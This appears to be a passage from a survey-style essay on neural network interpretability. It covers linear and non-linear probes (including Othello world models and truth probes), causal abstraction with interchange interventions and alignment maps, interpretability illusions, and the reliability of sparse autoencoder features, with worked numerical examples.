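Removing information about part of speech from BERT's activations did far more harm than removing random directions, which suggests that BERT uses that information. The start of a phrase was also easy to read from the activations, but removing it did no harm. Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the harm from removal across the six properties they tested.

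The large effect of erasing information about grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the procedure erased 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and erasing 738 dimensions at random did nearly as much harm. In a second experiment, BERT predicted hidden words, as it did in training, and its accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of erasure.

Even if the result is negative, the network may have used the phrase information in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. The property might also survive in a form that later layers can use, because the method removes only what a linear probe can find. A positive result may be due to a correlate that was removed along with the property. Interchange interventions, which replace part of a state with the corresponding part from another input, allow a more specific test.

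### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known case uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move captures the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the captured discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million random games. It received only lists of moves such as "E3", without the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next legal move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because another copy of the model did almost as well after training on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves.

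They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, not much better than on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes reduced the error to 1.7%, while on the random network their error stayed at about 26%. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in a non-linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's discs. The accuracy of the best linear probe rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

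The labels matter so much because a linear probe can't work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and t are equal. Suppose a linear probe computes the score am + bt + c, where a positive score means "black". The score must be positive when m and t are both 1 and when they are both −1. Those two scores add up to 2c, so c must be positive. But the score must be negative in the two cases where m and t differ, and those scores also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions, but a non-linear one can easily combine m with t.

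The two descriptions carry the same information about the board, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them. The earlier probes were right about what the activations contained, but the conclusion about its format depended on which description the probes were trained to read. A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the model hardly tracked the board.

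Some evidence also suggests that the model uses the new description. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activations for an opponent's disc and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. Some of the model's attention heads also attended only to every second move, which makes sense if the model tracks the two players separately. However, "mine" and "the colour of the next disc to be played" apply to the same discs in every game, so these results can't distinguish between the two descriptions.

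The board representation doesn't explain everything the model does either. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes found the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. This became more common towards the end, when most squares are full and a simpler rule may be enough. But changing the board directions in end games changed the predicted moves as expected, so the model may use more than one method at once.

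The result doesn't seem to be specific to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar board features, and that a method that needs no labelled examples matched these features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

### Probes for truth

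A short program can compute the correct label for every square in Othello. Truth is harder to probe for, because people most want to use a truth probe on questions they can't answer.

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small classifier on a language model's activations for simple statements that people had labelled true or false. It did well above chance on topics not in its training data. But in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained classifiers of this sort on affirmative statements and found that they failed to generalise to negated ones.

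A probe can distinguish the true statement "Paris is in France" from the false statement "Paris is in Japan" by detecting that Paris is associated with France. Adding "not" reverses the truth of both statements but doesn't change the association, so a probe that relies on it will call "Paris is not in France" true. Testing the probe on affirmative statements about new topics won't expose the mistake, because association and truth go together there too.

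Levinstein and Herrmann also examined a method that Collin Burns and colleagues had published in 2022, which needs no labels. It turns each question into a pair of statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and looks for a probe whose outputs p₊ and p₋ make this loss small:

loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term is small when the probe is confident, which prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, but so do outputs of 0.1 and 0.9, so the loss alone doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood.

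Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed on basic tests, and they gave a general reason to expect trouble. Negating a statement switches whether it is true, and usually also whether most people would agree with it, so a probe for agreement could have just as low a loss as a probe for truth. This is the disjunction problem again, with "true" and "widely believed" in place of "dog" and "dog or fox at night".

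Adding negations to the training data would stop a probe from relying on simple association, and adding common misconceptions would help separate truth from popular belief. Each addition rules out an alternative explanation that somebody has thought of. But nobody can supply labels for questions that no human can answer, so we can't check whether the probe generalises to them. The failures show that these probes hadn't isolated an internal state that tracks truth, but language models may still have one.

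### When the network changes

Probes can also stop working because the network has changed. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, which proposes using probes to check verbal explanations of activations, Dingeto (2026) fitted probes to a model and then continued training the model. Within 1,500 steps, the probes' performance had fallen nearly to chance, but the information was still in the activations. Dingeto ran the old and new versions of the model on the same inputs and fitted an affine map, which multiplies by fixed numbers and adds constants, from one set of activations to the other. This restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotating the activation space recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the directions had also changed relative to one another.

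A claim about what a direction means therefore has to specify the version of the network, and anyone who monitors a model during training has to realign the probes regularly. Realignment is easy because fitting the map requires no labels, but for the same reason it can't correct a probe that was reading the wrong property. A truth probe that was actually tracking popular belief before the update will still track it afterwards.

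## Does intervening on a state show what it means?

A probe shows only a correlation, and erasing or adding a direction shows only that the network reacts to a disturbance. A claim about what a state means usually implies something more specific. For example, if a state means "the first pair matches", then replacing it with the state for a pair that doesn't match should change the network's answer exactly as the same replacement would change the answer of a procedure that checks each pair and then compares the results.

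To test whether a network follows a particular procedure, a researcher has to write the procedure down and say which part of the network corresponds to which step. The theory of causal abstraction provides a way to do both. It works very well on small examples, but the results depend heavily on how freely the researcher may translate the network's numbers into the steps of the procedure.

### Swapping part of a state

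A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Geiger and colleagues use a small circuit for the pairs task. Four variables, A₁ to A₄, describe the objects, and each is 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 if they aren't, and B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, which means the answer is "same". A neural network is also a causal model, because it computes each number from earlier ones by a fixed rule, but it has far more variables.

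An intervention on a causal model replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and runs everything else as usual. An interchange intervention uses the value the variable takes for a different input, called the source. The input being processed is called the base. Suppose the base has a matching first pair and a non-matching second pair, so B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. If the source's first pair doesn't match, the interchange sets B₁ to 0. Both pairs now count as non-matching, so C becomes 1. Researchers do the same to a network by copying some of its activations from a run on the source into a run on the base, which they often call activation patching.

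An alignment map translates the network's states into the variables of the simpler model. The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in a chosen set. Here Lᵢ is the network after intervention i, τ is the alignment map, H is the simpler model, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on it. On the left, we alter the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we make the corresponding change to the simpler model and run that. As Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, explain, it must make no difference whether one runs the detailed model and then translates, or translates first and then runs the simple one.

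The condition is demanding because it covers runs in which someone changes a value partway through. Two programs can give the same answer to every ordinary input and still behave differently in those runs.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues give an example with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first hidden layer calculates differences:

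h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

ReLU replaces a negative number with zero. With inputs of 0 and 1, the two units for a pair are both 0 if the pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, so that p and q are 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The units of the second hidden layer are ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output gives them weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so

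y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

An output above 0 means "relations differ" and an output of 0 means "relations agree". The alignment map sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂, B₂ to 1 if h₃ = h₄, and C to 1 if y is 0.

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | differ |
| Source (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | differ |
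| Base with the source's first two hidden units | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | agree |

In the last row, the swap makes the first pair count as a mismatch. The second pair is also a mismatch, so the circuit predicts "agree", and the network outputs that answer. The minus signs in the last set of weights are essential because with +0.99, the altered run would produce 1.98 and the prediction would fail.

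One successful swap proves little, but here we can check every swap. If every input is 0 or 1, p and q can each only be 0 or 1, which gives four cases. The output is 0 when p and q are equal and 0.01 when they aren't. Every swap of one pair or both leads to one of these cases, so the condition holds for all interchange interventions on such inputs.

It doesn't hold for all numbers. For the input (1, 0, 0.001, 0), neither pair matches, but p is 1 and q is 0.001, so the output is about 0.008 and the network wrongly answers "differ". A similar problem occurs if someone sets h₁ and h₂ both to 1, which no input does. The alignment map translates this as a match because the two values are equal, but p is 2, so the later layers treat the pair as a mismatch. This is a good reason to copy values from real runs instead of inventing them.

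The example also shows how a swap can reveal something a probe misses. The third unit of the second layer is p itself, so a probe could read perfectly from it whether the first pair matches. But if we change only that unit to its other value, the network gives the circuit's answer for only one of the four combinations of p and q, because the layer's first two units still reflect the old value. The third unit is therefore only part of the vehicle at that layer.

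Swaps also give some evidence about how specific a state's content is. The hidden values (1, 0) and (0, 1) both mean that the first pair doesn't match, but they differ in which object has the larger number. Englberger and Dhami point out that a causal abstraction of this kind may merge two values only if they have the same effect on whatever they influence. These two values have the same effect, so describing both as "no match" leaves out nothing that the later layers use.

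Geiger and colleagues suggest that a state inherits its content from the variable it matches. Here, h₁ and h₂ together would inherit the content "the first pair matches" from B₁. As with causal-role theories generally, something else has to link the state to things outside the network.

### Finding the right directions

In trained networks, a variable rarely has a few units to itself. Suppose a layer has two units whose sum carries the variable we care about and whose difference carries something else. The base produces the activation (3, 1) and the source produces (2, 4). Copying only the first unit from the source into the base gives (2, 1), which changes both the sum and the difference. To change only the sum, we first convert each activation to its sum and difference, which are (4, 2) for the base and (6, −2) for the source. Replacing the base's sum with the source's and keeping the base's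 difference gives (6, 2), which converts back to unit values of (4, 2).

Using the sum and difference as coordinates amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees, apart from a change of scale. In a real network nobody knows the right angle in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger developed with other colleagues, finds it by training:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many coordinates each variable of the simple model will get.
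2. Start with some rotation φ of the activation space.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, rotate both activations, copy the coordinates for one variable from the source to the base, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Make the same swap in the simple model and take its answer as the target.
5. Adjust φ slightly to make the target answer more probable, keeping the network's weights fixed, and repeat with new inputs.

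The altered activation is h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h_base), φ(h_source))). The alignment map first applies the rotation φ, then reads each variable off its assigned coordinates. Arguments about how flexible an alignment map may be concern the first part.

Researchers score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps after which the network gives the simple model's answer. In the worked network, the accuracy for B₁ is 100% at the first hidden layer. If matches and mismatches are equally common, it is 62.5% for the third unit of the second layer. Half the swaps there succeed because they copy in the value that was already present, and a quarter of the others succeed too. Swapping something irrelevant would score 50%, so only a score well above that means much.

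### Why a flexible map can match any algorithm

A rotation is a linear function, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues proved what follows if any invertible function is allowed. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be arranged in a numbered list, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
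3. In every layer, for every possible answer, some activation leads the rest of the network to prefer that answer without a tie.
4. The network is big enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network for interventions that use values from actual runs. The first four assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1 if one ignores rounding.

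The proof builds the alignment map like a lookup table. Each activation identifies the input it came from, and that input determines the value every variable of the algorithm should have. The map gives each activation new coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the activation. This is possible because there are more real numbers than items on any numbered list.

Now someone copies one coordinate from a source to a base. The resulting mixture never occurs in an ordinary run, so whoever builds the map can choose which activation it translates back into. They work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap and choose an unused activation from which the network gives that answer, which assumption 3 guarantees is always available. The altered network then agrees with the algorithm every time, but only because the map's builder chose the activations to make it agree.

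For the pairs task, one could match the network in this way to an algorithm that compares each pair first, or to one that stores only the first object and does everything else in a single final step. If a state's content comes from the variable it matches, the same activations would have different content under each map.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised an earlier version of this problem when they argued that ordinary physical objects carry out almost any computation if we can freely choose how to map physical states to computational states. A common reply was that an object must also have the right causal structure to carry out a computation. David Chalmers added that the parts of the computation's state must correspond to separate parts of the object. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, because the constructed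 matches respond correctly to interventions.

### Matching networks that can't do the task

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but it doesn't establish that training would find one. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with the pairs task, in which each of the four objects is a list of four numbers. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 units and got over 99% of ordinary inputs right. They compared rotations with non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks, which are flexible but can always be run backwards.

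With rotations, the algorithm that compares both pairs matched well in the early layers and much less well in the third. With the non-linear maps, it matched almost perfectly in all three. An algorithm that separately computes only the comparison for the first pair gave the same results. The rotation results alone would suggest that the comparisons take place early and are harder to find later, but this difference between layers disappeared with the non-linear maps.

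For the algorithm that merely stores the first object, however, interchange intervention accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect one exists. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on 1,280,000 swaps didn't exceed 55% even on those swaps, but one trained on only 1,000 fitted more than 99% of them. The required table was probably too large for the map. Geiger and colleagues cite this difficulty as a sign of how contrived the maps must be. That is fair for this algorithm, but maps for the other two were easy to train.

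Sutter and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights, and the most flexible map still reached over 80% accuracy on new swaps. They also tested Pythia, a family of small open language models, on a task in which a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with an unfinished sentence like "Kristi gave something to". The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name for ABAB and the first name for ABBA.

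Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. It also matched, less accurately, the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover any of these networks because they violate the fifth assumption. The results show that training a flexible map can produce a match with an algorithm that the network doesn't carry out. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network carries out an algorithm if nobody knows how much the map contributed to the match.

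### Should the map be linear?

An obvious remedy is to go back to rotations and other linear maps. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment by Sutter and colleagues in which the right answer was known in advance. Their task has three pairs, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, then whether the middle and last pairs both match, and returns "yes" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and, separately, whether either outer pair does. The two algorithms always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

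They trained one network to hold the intermediate results of the first algorithm in its second layer. At that layer, linear maps gave essentially perfect accuracy for the first algorithm and about 75% for the second. They trained another network to use the second algorithm, and the linear scores reversed, with about 65% for the first. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect scores for both algorithms in both networks. So the scores showed which algorithm a network was using only when the maps were restricted to linear ones.

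This is encouraging, but the training had placed the intermediate results in particular units, which is an easy case for a linear map. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Some small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, store repeated symbols in "onion" representations, where a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its length encodes the position in the sequence. Geiger and colleagues write that no one has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This may be partly because most of the studies they list looked only for linear ones.

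In the ordinarily trained networks for the three-pair task, the linear score for the first algorithm in the last two layers rose and then fell during training, while the non-linear score stayed near perfect. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the networks stored the variables in a simple format first and in a more complicated one later. If they are right, someone using only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the networks had abandoned the algorithm.

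Linear maps can also learn part of the task themselves, and this may have happened in the names task. Their accuracy roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's own performance during training, as one would hope, but it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy without any intervention.

A compromise is to try maps of increasing complexity and report how much complexity is needed. For the same model, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout training, while maps with one or two layers reached it only later in training. This indicates how accessible the variable has become. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much, and the debate over how much power to allow a probe ended without settling this either.

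### Does the match hold for new inputs?

We can also test an alignment map on inputs unlike those used to train it. There is no reason to expect a lookup table to pass this test. In the main experiment with names, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues repeated it with entirely different names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with a complex map. For the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear one reasonably well.

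This is a much better control than testing on new sentences. It distinguishes a trained model from a random one without assuming that representations are linear. An untrained copy of the network is also a useful baseline for any experiment of this kind.

Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their reply. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm for which there is a suitable map, however contrived, because the map lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do on untried inputs or after more training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help them predict that.

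A second circuit for the pairs task illustrates the difference. It calculates the final answer from all four inputs in one step. It also has a variable that records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else uses that variable. A one-to-one translation turns this circuit into the original one with B₁ and B₂. But to set the translated B₁ to "no match", one has to replace the rule for the final answer with one that outputs "same" whenever the second pair doesn't match. The intervention supplies the step that the circuit was supposed to contain. If the child who moves on from shapes and faces to arrows uses the original circuit, we can expect success as soon as the child can tell the arrows apart. The second circuit gives us no reason to expect that.

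There is some evidence that the better kind of match helps with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others that used linear maps to locate variables in language models. Those variables helped predict how the models would behave on changed versions of a task. For instance, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might use Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

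It remains unclear how different the new inputs have to be. The 80% score on small random networks and both algorithms' near-perfect scores on the three-pair task came from swaps that weren't in the training data, so a fresh sample of the same kind isn't enough. New names are a harder test, but a map that passes might fail on sentences with three people. A researcher has to decide which variations belong to the task, and for a task like summarising a text, nobody has a complete list.

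Passing the test with new names suggests that the trained model has a reusable state that distinguishes ABAB from ABBA sentences. It doesn't identify the algorithm, because a rival algorithm might also pass, and the experiment didn't include one.

### More than one explanation can fit

Even a strict method can return several explanations of the same network. Sutter and colleagues report that Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms could match one network, and that one algorithm could match different subspaces of it.

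Two different explanations of the same network can both be correct. In the worked network, the circuit with B₁ and B₂ is a causal abstraction, but so is a less detailed model that contains only B₁ and computes everything else in one step. Explanations conflict when they have different intermediate steps, as the two algorithms for three pairs do. The researcher then needs a further test for which they predict different results. For example, the researcher could copy in only the network's state for "the middle pair matches", which is a variable in the second algorithm but not in the first. Such a test can be informative if the maps are limited to rotations, but with unrestricted maps either algorithm could be made to pass.

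Finding the same algorithm in two subspaces is a different problem. The network may hold two copies of a variable, in which case both claims about where the variable is held are true. Or intervening on one of the subspaces may change the answer even though that subspace doesn't hold the variable.

### When a swap works for the wrong reason

In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion". As Sutter and colleagues explain it, changing a subspace can alter a network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the variable the researcher had in mind.

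A made-up layer with two units shows how this can happen. The first unit is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, but later layers don't use it. The second unit is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but raising it would make the network output the answer for a matching pair. The network's actual comparison takes place elsewhere. Suppose the base activation is (0, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0). Copying either unit alone from the source has no effect. But if we copy the source's sum of the two units and keep the base's difference between them, we get (0.5, 0.5). This raises the second unit, so the answer changes as if we had found the state for "the first pair matches".

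Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't prevent this, because the sum and difference are linear. Testing on new inputs may not expose it either, since the same swap would work on any pair that the first unit classifies correctly.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace rather than from a basic flaw in the method. They also argued that whether something counts as an illusion depends on one's definition of causality, as did Frederik Hytting Jørgensen and colleagues in 2025. This argument has some merit. It is true that the combined direction controls the answer in the made-up layer, but false that the network uses that direction to represent a matching pair, because on ordinary inputs the second unit never changes and the first doesn't affect the later layers.

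One way to catch such a case is to check whether an ordinary input could have produced the altered state. In the worked network, the input (1, 0, 0, 1) produces the swapped hidden values (1, 0, 0, 1), but no ordinary input to the made-up layer produces (0.5, 0.5). The check is harder to apply to a large model because almost any swap creates a combination of numbers that has never occurred before, so someone has to set a limit on how unusual the altered state can be.

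A swap can also fail even when the state has the proposed meaning. If a network keeps two copies of a comparison and either is enough to produce the answer, changing one copy may not change the answer. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Aaron Mueller showing that tests based on changing one thing at a time can miss real causes. Swapping both copies would reveal them, but a researcher would have to suspect that there are two to try it.

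## Are there basic units inside a network whose meanings can be listed?

Probes and swaps test for a meaning that a researcher already has in mind. If a network had basic units with one meaning each, we could list the units, work out what each one means, and perhaps find meanings nobody had thought to look for.

Neurons, the individual units of a layer, are the obvious candidates, but they are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) examines a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model, that earlier researchers had marked as possibly having a single meaning. The neuron responded both to quantities and to indefinite articles such as "a".

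One possible reason is that the directions the network uses to represent variables don't line up with its neurons, as in the layer where the sum and the difference of two units carried separate variables. Rotating the axes fixes this, but it isn't enough if a layer stores more features than it has units.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units, and the network has to keep track of whether a text is about music, is in French, or contains a date. It can give each feature its own direction, with 120 degrees between them:

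music = (1, 0), French = (−0.5, 0.87), date = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the results. For a text that is only about music, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for music and −0.5 for the other two features. ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so all three readings are correct. For a French text about music, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for music and French are 0.5 each instead of 1. If all three features are present, the directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them.

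The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each of the three appears independently in 5% of texts, two or more appear together in only about 0.7%. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. It makes neurons polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several features. The first unit here, for example, goes up for music and down for both French and dates.

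Spaces with more dimensions have room for many more directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for directions at right angles. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so a network could store many features beyond one per dimension with little interference.

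The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Together with superposition, it implies that an activation x is a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each f is a feature's direction and each a is its strength. The number of features m is much larger than the number of dimensions, but most of the strengths are zero for any given input. The hypothesis may not hold for every concept. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, mention a 2024 finding that GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a cycle, and a cycle needs at least two dimensions.

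### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions and strengths from the activations alone, without any labels. Its encoder calculates a strength for each feature in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder then uses these strengths to rebuild the activation as a sum of dictionary directions d₁ to dₘ:

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts the weights W_enc, the constants b_enc and b_dec, and the directions to make this loss small:

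loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Some versions, called TopK, have no sparsity penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

Without the sparsity penalty, many sums would fit an activation equally well. The activation (1, 0) equals 1 × music, but it also equals 1.5 × music + 0.5 × French + 0.5 × date, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. The strengths add up to 1 in the first sum and 2.5 in the second, so the first has the lower penalty.

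Real dictionaries are large. For the small model Gemma-2-2B, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on activations of 2,304 numbers. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts on which it is active. Early dictionaries contained features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and such a dictionary can look like a list of what the network represents.

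That reading requires the units to be canonical, which Leask and colleagues define as unique, complete and atomic. A set of units is unique if no alternative set is equally good, complete if nothing is missing, and atomic if no unit breaks down into smaller ones. A low loss doesn't guarantee any of these properties.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder, each with the correct number of features, and measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces.

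When every direction was equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance. With a cosine similarity above 0.8 counted as a find, one of these three found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK found 99.9%. In a more realistic test, where some directions were far more common than others, all four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions, and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

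The test may be harder than the real task, because its 20 active features share only 100 dimensions, whereas the Gemma dictionaries used 80 to 320 features at a time for 2,304 dimensions. But TopK's success in the first version shows that the right answer could be found, and the other types' explained variance hardly showed that they had missed it.

### Features with holes in them

Features tend to split in larger dictionaries. A feature for mathematics, for example, may become separate features for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". This isn't much of a problem, since anyone who wants a single feature can combine the two.

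A more serious problem is absorption. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means that a feature is active on all the right words and no others. But it was inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. A feature for the word "short" in its various forms was active instead.

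Switching off the "short" feature made the model much less likely to name S as the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the "short" feature had absorbed the information about the first letter.

Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Representing the word "short" with both takes two strengths of 1, for a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can produce the same activation with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. Combining features this way lowers the penalty whenever one feature occurs only together with another, more general one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public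 ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't get rid of it.

"Starts with S, except for 'short'" describes the first feature's activity better than "starts with S", just as "dog or fox at night" describes the state in the dog-flap network better than "dog". In this case, though, the problem seems to be the dictionary, because the network's own activation for "short" still contains the "starts with S" direction, and the model uses it. The direction may therefore represent "starts with S" even if the dictionary's feature is an unreliable guide to when the direction is present.

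### Dictionaries that disagree

If features were canonical, dictionaries of different sizes should agree once they were large enough. Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 Small. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction. An improvement meant that the smaller dictionary had lacked that information, while a worse reconstruction meant that it already represented the same thing. Both outcomes were common, and the improvements showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

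But a larger dictionary isn't always better. Imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe any coloured shape with two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs only "blue square", which makes the description sparser. When Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. Their result doesn't establish whether the network itself builds such meanings out of parts.

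Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a sparse autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data would produce approximately the same directions and strengths, apart from their order and sign. Existing ones are far from identifiable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. The dictionaries shared only 30% of their features.

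In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another dictionary had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

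Deleting some of the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones.

Even the unstable features weren't just noise, since those from different runs lay in much the same region of activation space, although their individual directions differed. The region may be a real part of the network's organisation, but nothing singles out one set of directions within it.

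Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that easily computed statistics from a single TopK training run predict feature stability well, so finding the stable features doesn't require training 96 dictionaries. Features with many close neighbours are more likely to be stable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction loss, which seems sensible. But stability doesn't prove that a feature is natural. If the sparsity penalty favours a combined "blue square" feature, or a feature that fails to fire on "short", the same mistake could recur in every run.

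### Dictionaries for random networks

An untrained network is a useful baseline for dictionaries, as it is for alignment maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each dictionary and used the descriptions to predict which words in a text would activate each feature.

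The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially larger ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

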